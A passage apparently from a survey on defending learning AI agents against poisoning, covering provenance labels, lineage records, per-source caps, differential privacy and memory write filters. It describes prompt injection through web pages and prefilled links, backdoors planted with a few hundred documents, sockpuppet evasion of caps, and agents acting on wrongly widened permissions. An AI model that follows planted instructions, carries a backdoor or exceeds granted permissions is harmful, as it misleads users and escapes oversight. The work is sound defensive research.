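Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, build the whole agent around labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to the idea of two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a program. The other model reads the emails and web pages, and its answers fill in values without changing the program's steps. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the software checks this record before a tool call. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that this protection is only as good as the rules written for each tool.

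In FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner can read trusted tool results directly. Untrusted results go into storage, and the planner sees only a name for each. If the planner needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the second model can read the email and return a yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to insert anything. An admission filter could treat the stranger's guide the same way, by storing only a choice from a fixed list of settings formats.

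On the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. If the labels are correct, FIDES guarantees that untrusted text cannot trigger a forbidden action, however an attacker words it. Labelling was easy in this test because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the text is true, so a planted email could still spoil a summary without triggering any forbidden action.

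The protection cost many completed tasks, even with no attack under way. These are the completion rates with GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from the model handling stored values badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But a better model cannot recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Learning agents have the same problem, since much of what they could usefully learn is in documents that somebody else wrote.

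Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, keeps the labels when an agent reuses results from earlier requests. The planner sees a description of each stored result, and the label comes back with the result when the agent uses it. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. Switching on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on ordinary AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version with several linked requests.

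If the labels are lost when data is written to memory, the rest of the design helps little later. Louck tested rules in the style of CaMeL and FIDES on an agent that treated everything in memory as trusted, and direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time. That result is specific to this configuration. SPA avoids the problem by storing the label with the data.

### Prompts that the user did not write

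FIDES and SPA both assume that the user's messages are trustworthy. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some websites break this assumption with a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves.

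These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not say how many assistants stored the text, and it reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The case still shows why "user" is too coarse a label. The prompt arrives in the user's message box, from the user's account, after the user clicks, so a simple provenance check would trust the company's advertisement as much as the developer's correction.

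The assistant's software can detect the difference because the text arrives through a link. A better label would record whether the user typed a passage, pasted it or opened it through a link. With that label, an assistant could carry out the summary requested in a pre-filled prompt without learning from the prompt. *PerMIT* has a separate label for typed text. Pasted text is harder to classify, since a developer may paste her own notes or a stranger's error report. Fei and colleagues count pasted text as the user's, so their authentication would protect a planted sentence in it just as it would a real request.

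### Lineage and signatures for training data

A note in external memory can keep its provenance label for as long as it exists, but a model's weights have no place to store a label for each thing learned. Under a strict join, a single untrusted example would make the entire model untrusted, and the label would no longer be useful for making decisions. A provenance filter for fine-tuning or test-time training therefore has to act before the update, whereas a memory system can store a doubtful record and restrict its use later.

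A training example may be several steps from its source by the time it reaches such a filter. The stranger's guide influences a session, a program selects part of the log, and another model may rewrite that part as a clean example. Dataset lineage is the record of these steps. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record for agent memory, and the system's parts would also suit a training set.

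Each record names its writer and lists its parents, the earlier records that went into it. It also contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the original data that reveals any later change to it. The writer cryptographically signs the record, and an append-only log makes it hard to alter or remove entries unnoticed.

For training data, the writer field should name the exact model and version that generated each example, because a model can pass on traits through examples that look harmless. If a source later turns out to be bad, the developer can use the lineage to find every example derived from it, remove those examples, and retrain from weights saved before the model was trained on them.

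Signatures alone are a weak filter, because when an agent summarises a poisoned page, its signature on the summary is still valid. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, signatures without lineage stopped one of three kinds of attack, while the full system stopped all three. Those tests used a fixed simulation of the attacker, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works as designed than of how it would perform in deployment.

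Tracing the lineage involves some guesswork. MemLineage estimates how strongly each parent influenced a new record and passes on the untrusted label only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In one simulation, the estimate was 0.9 for the first step from the source and shrank by 30% with each further step. By the fifth step it was about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the planted material would have lost its untrusted label. In Louck's tests, a similar defence that treated uncertain cases as trusted let through 47% of attacks that disguised their origin.

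Frequent retraining makes the problem worse. Each new version of Cursor's Composer helps produce the sessions that train the next one. Under the join, one untrusted session would taint everything the model produced afterwards. A developer would have to stop the taint from passing on at some point, perhaps by accepting a new version as trusted once it passes an effect test.

Test-time training leaves less time for checks, but a label check is fast enough to run before every update. The software can identify which passages in the context came from the web and could leave them out of the update. But once the agent has read the stranger's guide, its own reasoning and progress summaries inherit the guide's label, and Wang and colleagues' system trains on those too.

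### Correct labels on bad lessons

Karunanidhi stresses that a label records the channel the material came through. A trusted channel can still carry false statements, so a provenance filter would admit official documentation that has gone out of date, or the developer's mistaken memory of which file the script generates.

Somebody may also take over a trusted channel. Louck's guarantees assume that the software can verify who is at the other end, and a compromised tool's output would arrive with a trusted label. His requirement of two independent sources limits the damage from one compromised tool, but it doesn't help against a stolen user account, because the thief can give the user's approval. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) also includes employees, contractors and vendors among the possible attackers. An organisation might well mark these people as trusted,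 so they wouldn't need to steal an account, and they know the names and projects that make a false message convincing.

Legitimate users can also be the problem. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, users gradually wear down an assistant's refusals. Each message comes from the account's real owner, so a check on its origin won't flag it.

Some bad lessons do not come from a bad source. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had seven models keep running records of who could approve purchases, trades and security measures, with no attacker involved. When the models updated structured records step by step, the records wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and agents acted on these false permissions in 99% of trials.

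In one case, a manager allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limited this to lunches. A purchasing system later listed the caterer under lunches and refreshments, and the model widened the permission again. A source check could catch that mistake, because the purchasing system has no authority to grant permissions. But if the model had failed to record the manager's second message, its memory would still contain the old permission, and a source check would accept it because it was correctly attributed to the manager.

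## Limits on how much any one source can teach

A filter can limit how much any one source changes the agent, even if it cannot detect that a lesson is false or that its source is bad. A rate limit restricts how many items a source can contribute in a given time. A cap restricts the source's total number of items, or its share of all items. A bounded update restricts how much a single item can change the agent, however extreme the item is.

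A filter that applies a rate limit or a cap needs p to identify an item's source and H to count what that source has already contributed, but it does not need to evaluate x. An attacker therefore can't get past the limit by rewording items, and has to find more sources, more time or more effective items.

### A running average

The arithmetic is clearest for a learner that stores only the average of the data it has seen. Security software has used such learners to spot unusual web traffic. The software turns each request into a point (a list of numbers) and keeps the average of n points. It treats a new point within distance r of the average as normal and learns from it, but raises an alarm and ignores the point if it lies further away. A filter for an agent's notes could likewise turn each note into a list of numbers and hold back any note that is too far from the usual ones.

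An attacker who wants the software to accept a point far outside the circle can't do it with one planted point, because the filter rejects anything more than r from the average. But the attacker can plant a point at the edge of the circle, which moves the average slightly, then plant another at the new edge, and so on. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) proves that this is the fastest way to move the average and works out how many points it takes to move it by D times r.

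If the average keeps all its data, each planted point counts for less than the one before. The first moves the average by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i planted points, the shift in units of r is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

and solving for i gives about n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs 19,086. Moving the average twice as far would take about 402,000.

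This learner is difficult to corrupt because it has almost stopped learning. Kloft and Laskov point out that remembering everything defeats the purpose of updating, which is to keep up with a changing world. If old data lose weight at a fixed rate, a new point always has weight 1/n, and each planted point moves the average by r/n. The attacker then needs only D·n points, or 3,000 in the example. The shift grows in proportion to the number of planted points whether the software discards the oldest point, a random one or the one most similar to the new arrival.

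These figures assume that the attacker is the only one sending data. Honest points bring the average back, and their effect grows with the distance it has moved. Let ν be the share of planted points. An arriving point adds νr/n to the shift on average, while honest points remove a fraction (1 − ν)/n of whatever shift there is. The two effects balance at

shift = r · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the average by about 0.053r, however long the attack goes on.

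| What happens to old data | What the attacker needs for a shift of D·r | With n = 1,000 and D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The average keeps everything | n(e^D − 1) points | 19,086 points |
| Old data fade | D·n points | 3,000 points |
| Old data fade, and honest points keep arriving | More than a share D/(1 + D) of the traffic | More than 75% of the traffic |

Kloft and Laskov's theorems confirm all three results, though one sentence in the article has the last inequality backwards and implies that an attack fails if its target is too close. The distance check alone only determines how long the attack takes. Adding a rate limit makes the attack take longer. An attacker who can plant ten points a day needs 300 days to plant 3,000, and somebody may notice in that time. A limit on the attacker's share prevents the average from ever reaching some places.

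### When the filter starts rejecting honest points

The formula for mixed traffic assumes that the filter admits every honest point, but a real filter applies the distance limit r to honest points too. As the average moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside the circle. The filter rejects these points, which would have done the most to bring the average back. Planted points then make up a larger share of what the filter admits, so the average moves faster and more honest points fall outside.

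Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false alarm rate. If the filter rejects more than a share α of honest points, the software stops learning and goes back to a saved version that it knows to be safe. The expected shift is then at most

r · (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this bound is 0.058r, hardly more than before. If the allowed false alarm rate were 50%, the bound would be 1.1r, about 20 times as much.

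The preprint of the same work, Kloft and Laskov (2010), reports tests on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of real attack. With no limit on the attacker's share of the traffic, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the 250 points used to compute the average. When the attacker's traffic was mixed with normal traffic, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15% of the total by the formula, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%. In a simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

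Kloft and Laskov consider a limit on traffic insufficient by itself, so they add the false alarm check. To measure false alarms reliably, they suggest collecting all data, good or bad, for a period such as 24 hours before the software learns from any of it. The developer of an agent could also keep a fixed collection of notes or sessions that people have checked, and regularly run the filter on them. If the filter begins to reject material that it used to admit, its standard for what is normal has changed.

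### A near-constant number of planted documents

A language model's weights are not an average, so these formulas cannot predict how many planted examples would corrupt a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The behaviour in this case was producing gibberish.

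When Souly and colleagues planted poisoned documents in pretraining data, 100 were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and it made little difference whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

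This makes percentage caps weaker as the dataset grows. If each source may supply at most 0.01% of the training examples, its allowance grows with the dataset, while the number of examples an attacker needs stays about the same. With a fixed cap of c items per identity, an attacker needs 250/c identities regardless of the dataset's size. The table uses c = 5.

| Examples in the training set | Allowance per identity at 0.01% | Identities needed for 250 examples | Identities needed with a fixed cap of 5 |
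|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 million | 100 | 3 | 50 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |

Clean data can make planted examples more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned small models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete bird name. At most 10% of the models' later answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names, the figure for one model, Gemma-3-4b, rose to 77%. They explain that the contrast with the clean examples teaches the model to connect the old-fashioned style with Michael's name. With only 100 obsolete names in the same total number of examples, the figure was 8%. A cap on the number of planted examples would therefore have helped here, but their falling share of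 the data would have given false reassurance.

The figure of 250 documents does not necessarily apply to every behaviour or training process, however. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training commercial models go through. They found that continued training on clean data gradually weakened one of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a rare trigger. They planted documents in the original training data and then trained the model further on clean examples. With 2,500 planted documents, the finished agent ran the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much planted text, it did so on 20%. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that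 some behaviours take far more than 250 documents.

Percentage limits are still useful against cruder attacks that try to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage to their predictions of clean text grew as a power of the corrupted share. Developers therefore have reason to use both limits, a fixed number per identity to guard against backdoors and a percentage for all doubtful sources combined to guard against general damage.

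All of these experiments used training sets that researchers had put together, not the logs of deployed agents. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the attacker supplied both the request and the answer, whereas someone using an agent writes only the requests and the reactions. An attacker might therefore need more than 250 sessions, or fewer if a rating can multiply the effect of a session. Developers would have to measure the number in their own systems before choosing c.

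### Fake accounts and missing identities

A cap per identity limits an attacker only to the extent that new identities are hard to get. If an account costs $20, the 50 accounts in the table cost $1,000. Lowering c to 1 raises the cost to $5,000, but it also makes the filter discard almost everything that the most active honest users could teach. A developer can make identities harder to get by requiring payment, a verified phone number or an account that is several months old, but none of these would deter a well-funded attacker for long.

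New sources can also start with less influence than established ones. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that many AI agents write and review together. A new agent gets the minimum voting weight and may not review other agents' work, and its contributions go into a separate queue for closer inspection. It gains influence as its record grows.

If the minimum weight is w, then m fake newcomers have a combined weight of m·w. If w is a tenth of a trusted member's weight, an attacker needs more than 100 fakes to outweigh ten trusted members. That is about ten times as many as if newcomers had full weight, but the defence still fails if fakes are easy enough to create. Fakes can also behave well until they are no longer newcomers. Johnson notes that banning an agent's identity has very little social effect on its owner, and leaves a full analysis of such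 attacks to later work.

Another approach is to detect accounts that belong to the same person and give them one shared allowance. Wikipedia's editors have long dealt with people who run several accounts. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) presents a program that compares what accounts write, and which works less well when they write little. Some people have legitimate reasons for a second account, and an honest editor who is wrongly accused can lose an account they value. An admission filter can tolerate more mistakes than Wikipedia can, because if it wrongly links two colleagues, the agent learns less from each but nobody loses access to anything.

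On much of the web, a filter cannot limit each author's share because it cannot tell who wrote what. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that a significant fraction of crawlable pages accept submissions without a login. It suggests giving such pages less weight or removing the comments before training. A filter could also treat each website as one source, but then the site's own writers would share a cap with anyone who comments, and a single commenter could use it up.

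A cap per user misses planted web pages. If 250 developers ask their agents to upgrade the same library, and all the agents read the same poisoned guide, the logs contain 250 sessions from 250 honest accounts, each well within its limit. To catch this, the filter must also count sessions by the source of their content, which requires lineage records like those in Ouyang and Hou's system.

### Differential privacy

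Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that no single person's data can change a statistic or a model much. Its original purpose is to protect privacy, because without this limit, somebody who sees the result could infer too much about whether a particular person's data were included. A defender against poisoning also wants to limit how much any one person's data can change the result.

The user-level version compares two training sets that are identical except that one of them also contains all the data from one user. Training involves chance, so either set could produce many different models. The training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every possible outcome,

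P(outcome with the user) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without the user)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Adding a second user multiplies the probability by at most e^ε again. After k users, the factor is at most e^(kε).

The outcome can be anything, such as the model recommending the address in the stranger's guide. If the probability of this is 0.1% without the attacker and ε = 0.1, an attacker with ten accounts can raise it by a factor of at most about 2.7, to 0.27%, whatever those accounts submit. With 250 accounts, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion, so the guarantee no longer provides a useful limit. Keeping the factor to about 2.7 against 250 accounts would require an ε of no more than about 0.004. Fake accounts are therefore as much of a problem for differential privacy as for caps.

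The usual method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In its user-level form, the software works out how each user's data would change the weights and shrinks, or "clips", any change larger than a limit C, which makes it a bounded update. It then adds up the results and adds random noise in proportion to C to hide what remains of any one user's contribution. In practice this gives a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small extra probability δ that also grows with the number of users.

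Both steps reduce accuracy. Clipping weakens the lessons that would change the model most, and noise makes every lesson less precise. The noise matters less when many users contribute to each update, because averaging over N users divides the noise by N. A company with millions of users could therefore use much stronger protection than a company with a few hundred, with the same loss of accuracy.

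Part of this drawback would remain even with a perfect algorithm. For example, only one developer might ever tell the agent that a script generates a certain file. If a model trained without her data would get this right 1% of the time, then with ε = 0.1, a model trained with her data can get it right at most 1.1% of the time. The guarantee restricts a lone expert as much as a lone attacker, so the model can learn only what many users teach it.

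Useful settings of DP-SGD may also be too loose for the guarantee to mean much. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences affect risks they were not designed for, applied DP-SGD to a backdoor in a language model. Where the defence had any effect, stricter settings suppressed the backdoor more. But the protection applied to single records, and it weakened as the number of planted records grew, up to 3,367. *Amulet* also cites an analysis of smaller models that attributes the protection against poisoning to clipping alone, at settings too loose to certify anything. If that holds for language models, a developer who cares only about poisoning might clip each user's contribution without adding noise, which would give up the guarantee but keep more accuracy.

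*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which planted data make a model memorise other people's secrets, and reports that differential privacy, as developers currently use it, does not prevent this. Developers who use differential privacy therefore cannot assume that planted data will have little effect.

### What to count in each channel

A limit on each source can be applied to more than one learning channel, but the same number usually won't suit them all. In external memory, one record can be enough to affect what the agent does, because the agent retrieves the few notes that best match the task instead of averaging all of them. A false note about the settings address may be the only one on the subject. In the MPBench tests with Hermes, a single planted text was usually enough to affect a later session. An attacker doesn't need many records, except where repeating a claim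 helps to get it into a summary.

Systems that look up documents before answering are also vulnerable to small numbers of planted documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. A cap of five items per identity would let a single account carry out this attack, although the same cap would force an attacker targeting a shared model to find 50 identities.

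A better limit for memory would be to retrieve only one record per source for each question, so that five planted documents from one account would count as one. This helps if other sources have written about the same subject. If none has, the filter has to ask for confirmation, as Louck's system does. Differential privacy is of little use for memory because it adds noise, and a personal memory is meant to preserve exactly what one user said.

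Caps per identity and differential privacy are best suited to fine-tuning a shared model, because the model has many users and an attacker usually needs many examples. The cap should count whatever the pipeline trains on. If a program cuts one long session into 40 training examples, a limit of five sessions per account would let each account contribute 200 examples, which is close to the 250 reported by Souly and colleagues.

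Test-time training may call for counting updates instead of documents. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) normally measures an attack's efficiency by how much data the attacker has to change, but it mentions the number of update steps as an alternative for attacks on the training process itself. Souly and colleagues have some evidence that steps matter. When they put more planted examples in each batch (the group of examples behind one change to the weights), the attack needed more examples to succeed. They suspect that the attack needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data, but have not tested this further.

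If they are right, a single document could do damage at test time by staying in view. Wang and colleagues' system updates every five steps, so a 100-step task would involve about 20 updates. The stranger's guide could contribute to several of them, directly or through the agent's later summaries. If a filter allowed each source to contribute to at most m updates and limited each update to a distance b, a source could directly move the weights by at most m·b in total.

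Unlike the guarantee from differential privacy, this bound doesn't limit how much the agent's behaviour can change, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on what the agent does. If the system resets the weights after each request, the filter can also restart its count from zero. If the changes persist, the filter's history must cover the agent's whole working life, or a source that contributes a little every day will eventually exceed any fixed distance.

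## Screening what is written to memory

Limits on each source do little to protect external memory, where one false note can be enough to mislead an agent. But because the notes are text, a filter can check each one before the agent stores it and again when a later task retrieves it. If both checks miss a bad note, someone can delete it and keep the rest. Once a model has been fine-tuned on a false sentence, such as one giving a wrong settings address, nobody can find that sentence in the weights and remove only what it taught.

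### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes by which text enters an agent's memory. The routes differ in what triggers the write and who decides the wording, so a check fits at a different point in each.

| Route | What triggers the write | Who decides the wording | Where a check fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to remember | A request in something the agent reads | Whoever wrote the request | Before the agent obeys, on who is asking |
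| Standing instruction to save useful facts | Any content that seems to qualify | The model | On the candidate record |
| Automatic summarising | A full context or the end of a session | The model, following a summarising prompt | On the material before the summary, then on the summary |
| Turning a finished task into a skill | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction or a success | The model | On the skill before the agent saves it, and on every revision |

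An agent that receives an explicit request to remember something stores what it is told, so the main check is whether the request came from the user. The advertising links described earlier exploit this route. Microsoft lists the link formats for ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and its own assistant, Copilot. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that the company has added protections to Copilot. Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026), an article from a news aggregator, says these include prompt filtering and memory controls. Neither these reports nor OpenAI's documentation of Codex's memory filters shows whether either assistant would block a false statement that contains no command or secret.

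A standing instruction is usually a line in the system prompt that tells the model to save whatever is relevant or important. Any page or message the model reads can then lead it to save a record, which it writes in its own words. For example, a stranger's upgrade guide only has to contain a claim that looks worth keeping for the model to save it.

An agent summarises its context when the context fills up or the session ends. Web pages and tool results take up much of the context, so outsiders have some influence over when this happens. The best time to screen the content is just before the summary mixes the sources.

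### Why skills need the strictest check

A skill is a stored procedure that the agent follows whenever a task seems to match it. After the upgrade, the coding agent might write a skill for upgrading libraries: read the guide, change the template, run the script, run the tests. If the guide contained a harmful step, the skill could too. The agent would then repeat that step in later upgrades, even for libraries the guide didn't cover.

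A skill can cause harm more directly than a false fact because it tells the agent what to do, while a false fact must first affect the agent's reasoning about a later task. Success is also a poor reason to trust a skill, since a task with a planted harmful step can still pass all its tests. Dash and colleagues found that Hermes, one of the two agents in their MPBench tests, saves new skills without inspecting them. It also revises skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as validated. Later steps can come to depend on the planted one, which makes it harder to remove. In 58% of the test cases for this attack route, the planted step ended up in a skill.

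A filter could compare each step of a new skill with the log of the original task and quarantine any step that only an outside text suggested. It could also run the skill in an isolated environment, but it would have to check which addresses the skill contacts and which files it changes, because an error-free run is the evidence that misleads Hermes. Every revision needs the same check, preferably against the last version a person approved. An agent probably writes far fewer skills than notes, so it could ask the user to approve each skill without interrupting too often.

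### Narrow write policies

Dash and colleagues partly blame vague write policies for the false facts that agents store, and they recommend spelling out what an agent may and may not save. The narrowest policy replaces free text with typed fields. A coding agent's memory might have one field for the project's package manager, with four permitted values, and another for a version number. A field with k permitted values can carry at most log₂ k bits, so the package manager field carries at most two, too few to encode an address or an instruction.

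An attacker could still get the agent to record the wrong package manager, but that is a much smaller problem than a planted command. The greater drawback is that the developer's remark about the template fits no field unless the designer anticipated it, and much of what an agent can usefully learn from experience is something nobody anticipated.

Splitting free text into separate facts is a milder measure and protects less. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases of planted memory on ten models and three types of storage. With no defence, the models gave the attacker's answer in 68% of cases when memory kept whole passages, 63% when memory also kept notes and summaries, and 57% when software split everything into sentence-like facts. Splitting helps because the agent may retrieve only some of the pieces.

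Torres and colleagues keep the free text but add typed labels. In the middle of their three policies, a judge model scores each candidate record from 0 to 1 for usefulness u, reliability r, type t and origin o. Ordinary software then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and admits the record if U is above 0.4 and V, the vulnerability score, is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1, a workflow 0.7, a preference 0.5, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. For origin, the user gets 1, an untrusted message 0.2 and an unknown source 0.

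An instruction from an untrusted sender has V = 0.8, so the filter rejects it. The developer's remark has V = 0 because she is the user, but the stranger's claim about the settings address also has V = 0 because it is a fact. If the judge rates that claim very useful and completely unreliable, U is 0.6 and the filter still admits the record. With the listed scores, V can exclude only instructions from untrusted or unknown sources and workflows from unknown ones.

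This probably explains much of the policy's poor performance. The policy still admitted about 70% or more of the planted emails and calendar invitations, which contained false facts or polite requests, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges.

Under the strictest policy, the judge scores the text on a seven-item checklist, which includes whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A low score on the potential for harm leads to rejection, whatever the other scores. A second judge then checks the scores and the source information for signs that the planted text has hijacked the first judge. This policy admitted an average of 15% of the planted messages with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

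Detection depends heavily on what the judge looks for. Torres and colleagues used PromptArmor's method to have a GPT model look for injected commands in the same attacks. The model caught 85% of the versions with direct instructions but only 6% of the politely worded ones. The checklist does better because it makes the judge check what the text could lead to, such as an email going to the wrong person.

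The strict policy also did little harm to the agents' ordinary work. In a simulated working week with one of the five memory systems, the strict policy or a further check at retrieval lowered an answer-quality score by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. However, Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and tested the defence against 16 attack scenarios written without knowledge of it.

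### Trust scores

A trust score stays with the record, so the software can use it again when the agent retrieves the record. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. All staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who wants the agent to confuse one patient with another.

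The filter gives every candidate record a combined score between 0 and 1. It checks whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. It also searches for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another. Only records with high scores enter memory. At retrieval, the software lowers each score according to the record's age and ignores records that fall below a threshold.

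With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and judge, the filter rejected all 23 candidate records, which kept poisoned records out of memory but also stored nothing useful. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 records and accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned. A retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the accepted records, because it relied on the filter's scores and the filter had given all 82 a perfect 1.0.

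Ageing would not have solved this either, because a poisoned record with a score of 1.0 loses trust at the same rate as a genuine one. By the time the software ignores the bad records, it also ignores the good ones from the same day. The filter could even compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a deployed agent could not do.

Both models are old, and a stronger judge would probably separate the records better. Gao and colleagues adapted the part of this defence that works before storage, and their version reduced the attacker's success rate from 63% to 27% in their tests.

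A memory can also store how likely each version of a fact is, instead of giving the whole record one score. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a system that updates these probabilities with new evidence and uses provenance to cap the updates as a defence against poisoning. On part of a common memory benchmark, storing probabilities did no better than keeping the latest statement. It helped when statements contradicted each other or went out of date, provided the system also had an estimate of each statement's reliability.

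### Keeping evidence apart from belief

An agent may need to remember a claim before it has good reason to believe it. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) introduces SAGE-Mem, which stores what the agent observes as evidence and promotes a claim to belief only if it has enough support from independent sources and nothing contradicts it. SAGE-Mem could hold the settings address from the stranger's guide as evidence. A blog post that copied the guide would not count as independent support, and official documentation with a different address would block the promotion.

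Pandey tested this on long conversations with planted claims. The comparison system, which screened only at retrieval, wrote every planted claim to memory, while SAGE-Mem wrote 0.4% of them. Planted material appeared in 15.8% of the comparison system's retrievals and at most 0.2% of SAGE-Mem's. However, SAGE-Mem also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack, from about 65% to 42% in one version of the results and from 64% to 46% in *Before It Persists* as presented at ICML.

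The results for web browsing depended heavily on the attack. A browser version of the system blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer. An extended version was tested against five kinds of attack, including text hidden in images. It stored 4% of the planted claims, compared with 26% for plain SAGE-Mem, but planted material still affected 37% of retrievals. Task completion fell from 20% to under 10%.

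Independent support is hard to check because five agents may report the same thing after reading the same outdated page. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a filter called GovMem that groups observations with a common source, prompt, tool or earlier event, so that it does not count them separately. GovMem also looks for counterevidence and limits each claim to the circumstances in which it holds. It then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

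They compared GovMem with simpler rules on 120 candidate records from their own project, which people had labelled by hand.

| Rule | Wrong among those promoted | Good records promoted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often a claim appears | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Check sources and scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GovMem | 3% | 45% | 69% |
| Send every claim without independent support to a person | 3% | 88% | 49% |
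| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |

Sending every doubtful claim to a person was as safe as GovMem, required less review, and saved more good records. GPT-5.5 required even less review but let through three times as large a share of bad records. A developer could reasonably prefer either approach to GovMem.

Qi and colleagues then examined 133 high-impact candidates from the logs of other coding agents. Human reviewers judged none of them safe to save automatically. The 11 that had passed GovMem's verification were records such as standard test output, file listings and notes on debugging a particular problem. The two reviewers disagreed on 55 of the 133 at first, mostly about whether to reject a record or examine it further, so human review is also a less consistent filter than the table might lead readers to think.

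### A separate gate for writes

All of these filters depend on the assumption that a rejected record stays out of memory. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* tests this assumption with a design called Mediated Write-Path. The software that runs the agent submits each candidate record to a separate gate, and only the gate has permission to write to memory.

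The order of these steps matters. The researchers also built a version that stores the record first, then applies the same policy and undoes the write if the policy rejects the record. The rejected record was removed from storage, but it had been visible until then, and the memory's version number had already changed. If several agents share a memory, one of them could read the record in that interval.

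Rejected text can also remain in the agent's context. The gate may refuse to store the stranger's address, but while the address is still in the conversation, the agent can use it in its next step or propose it again in other words. In 150 attack trials, the gate left no trace of any rejected record in storage, but rejected content reached the agent's next turn every time. That rate fell to zero when the researchers made the gate's decision control the next turn as well.

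The gate blocks only what its policy rules out, so it saved every planted text that came from a permitted source and contained no suspicious keywords. When the researchers made 20% of the source labels wrong at random, the gate still blocked at least 86.7% of the attacks that depended on labels, but the protection collapsed when an attacker forged the labels needed to pass.

### Twelve defences against the same attacks

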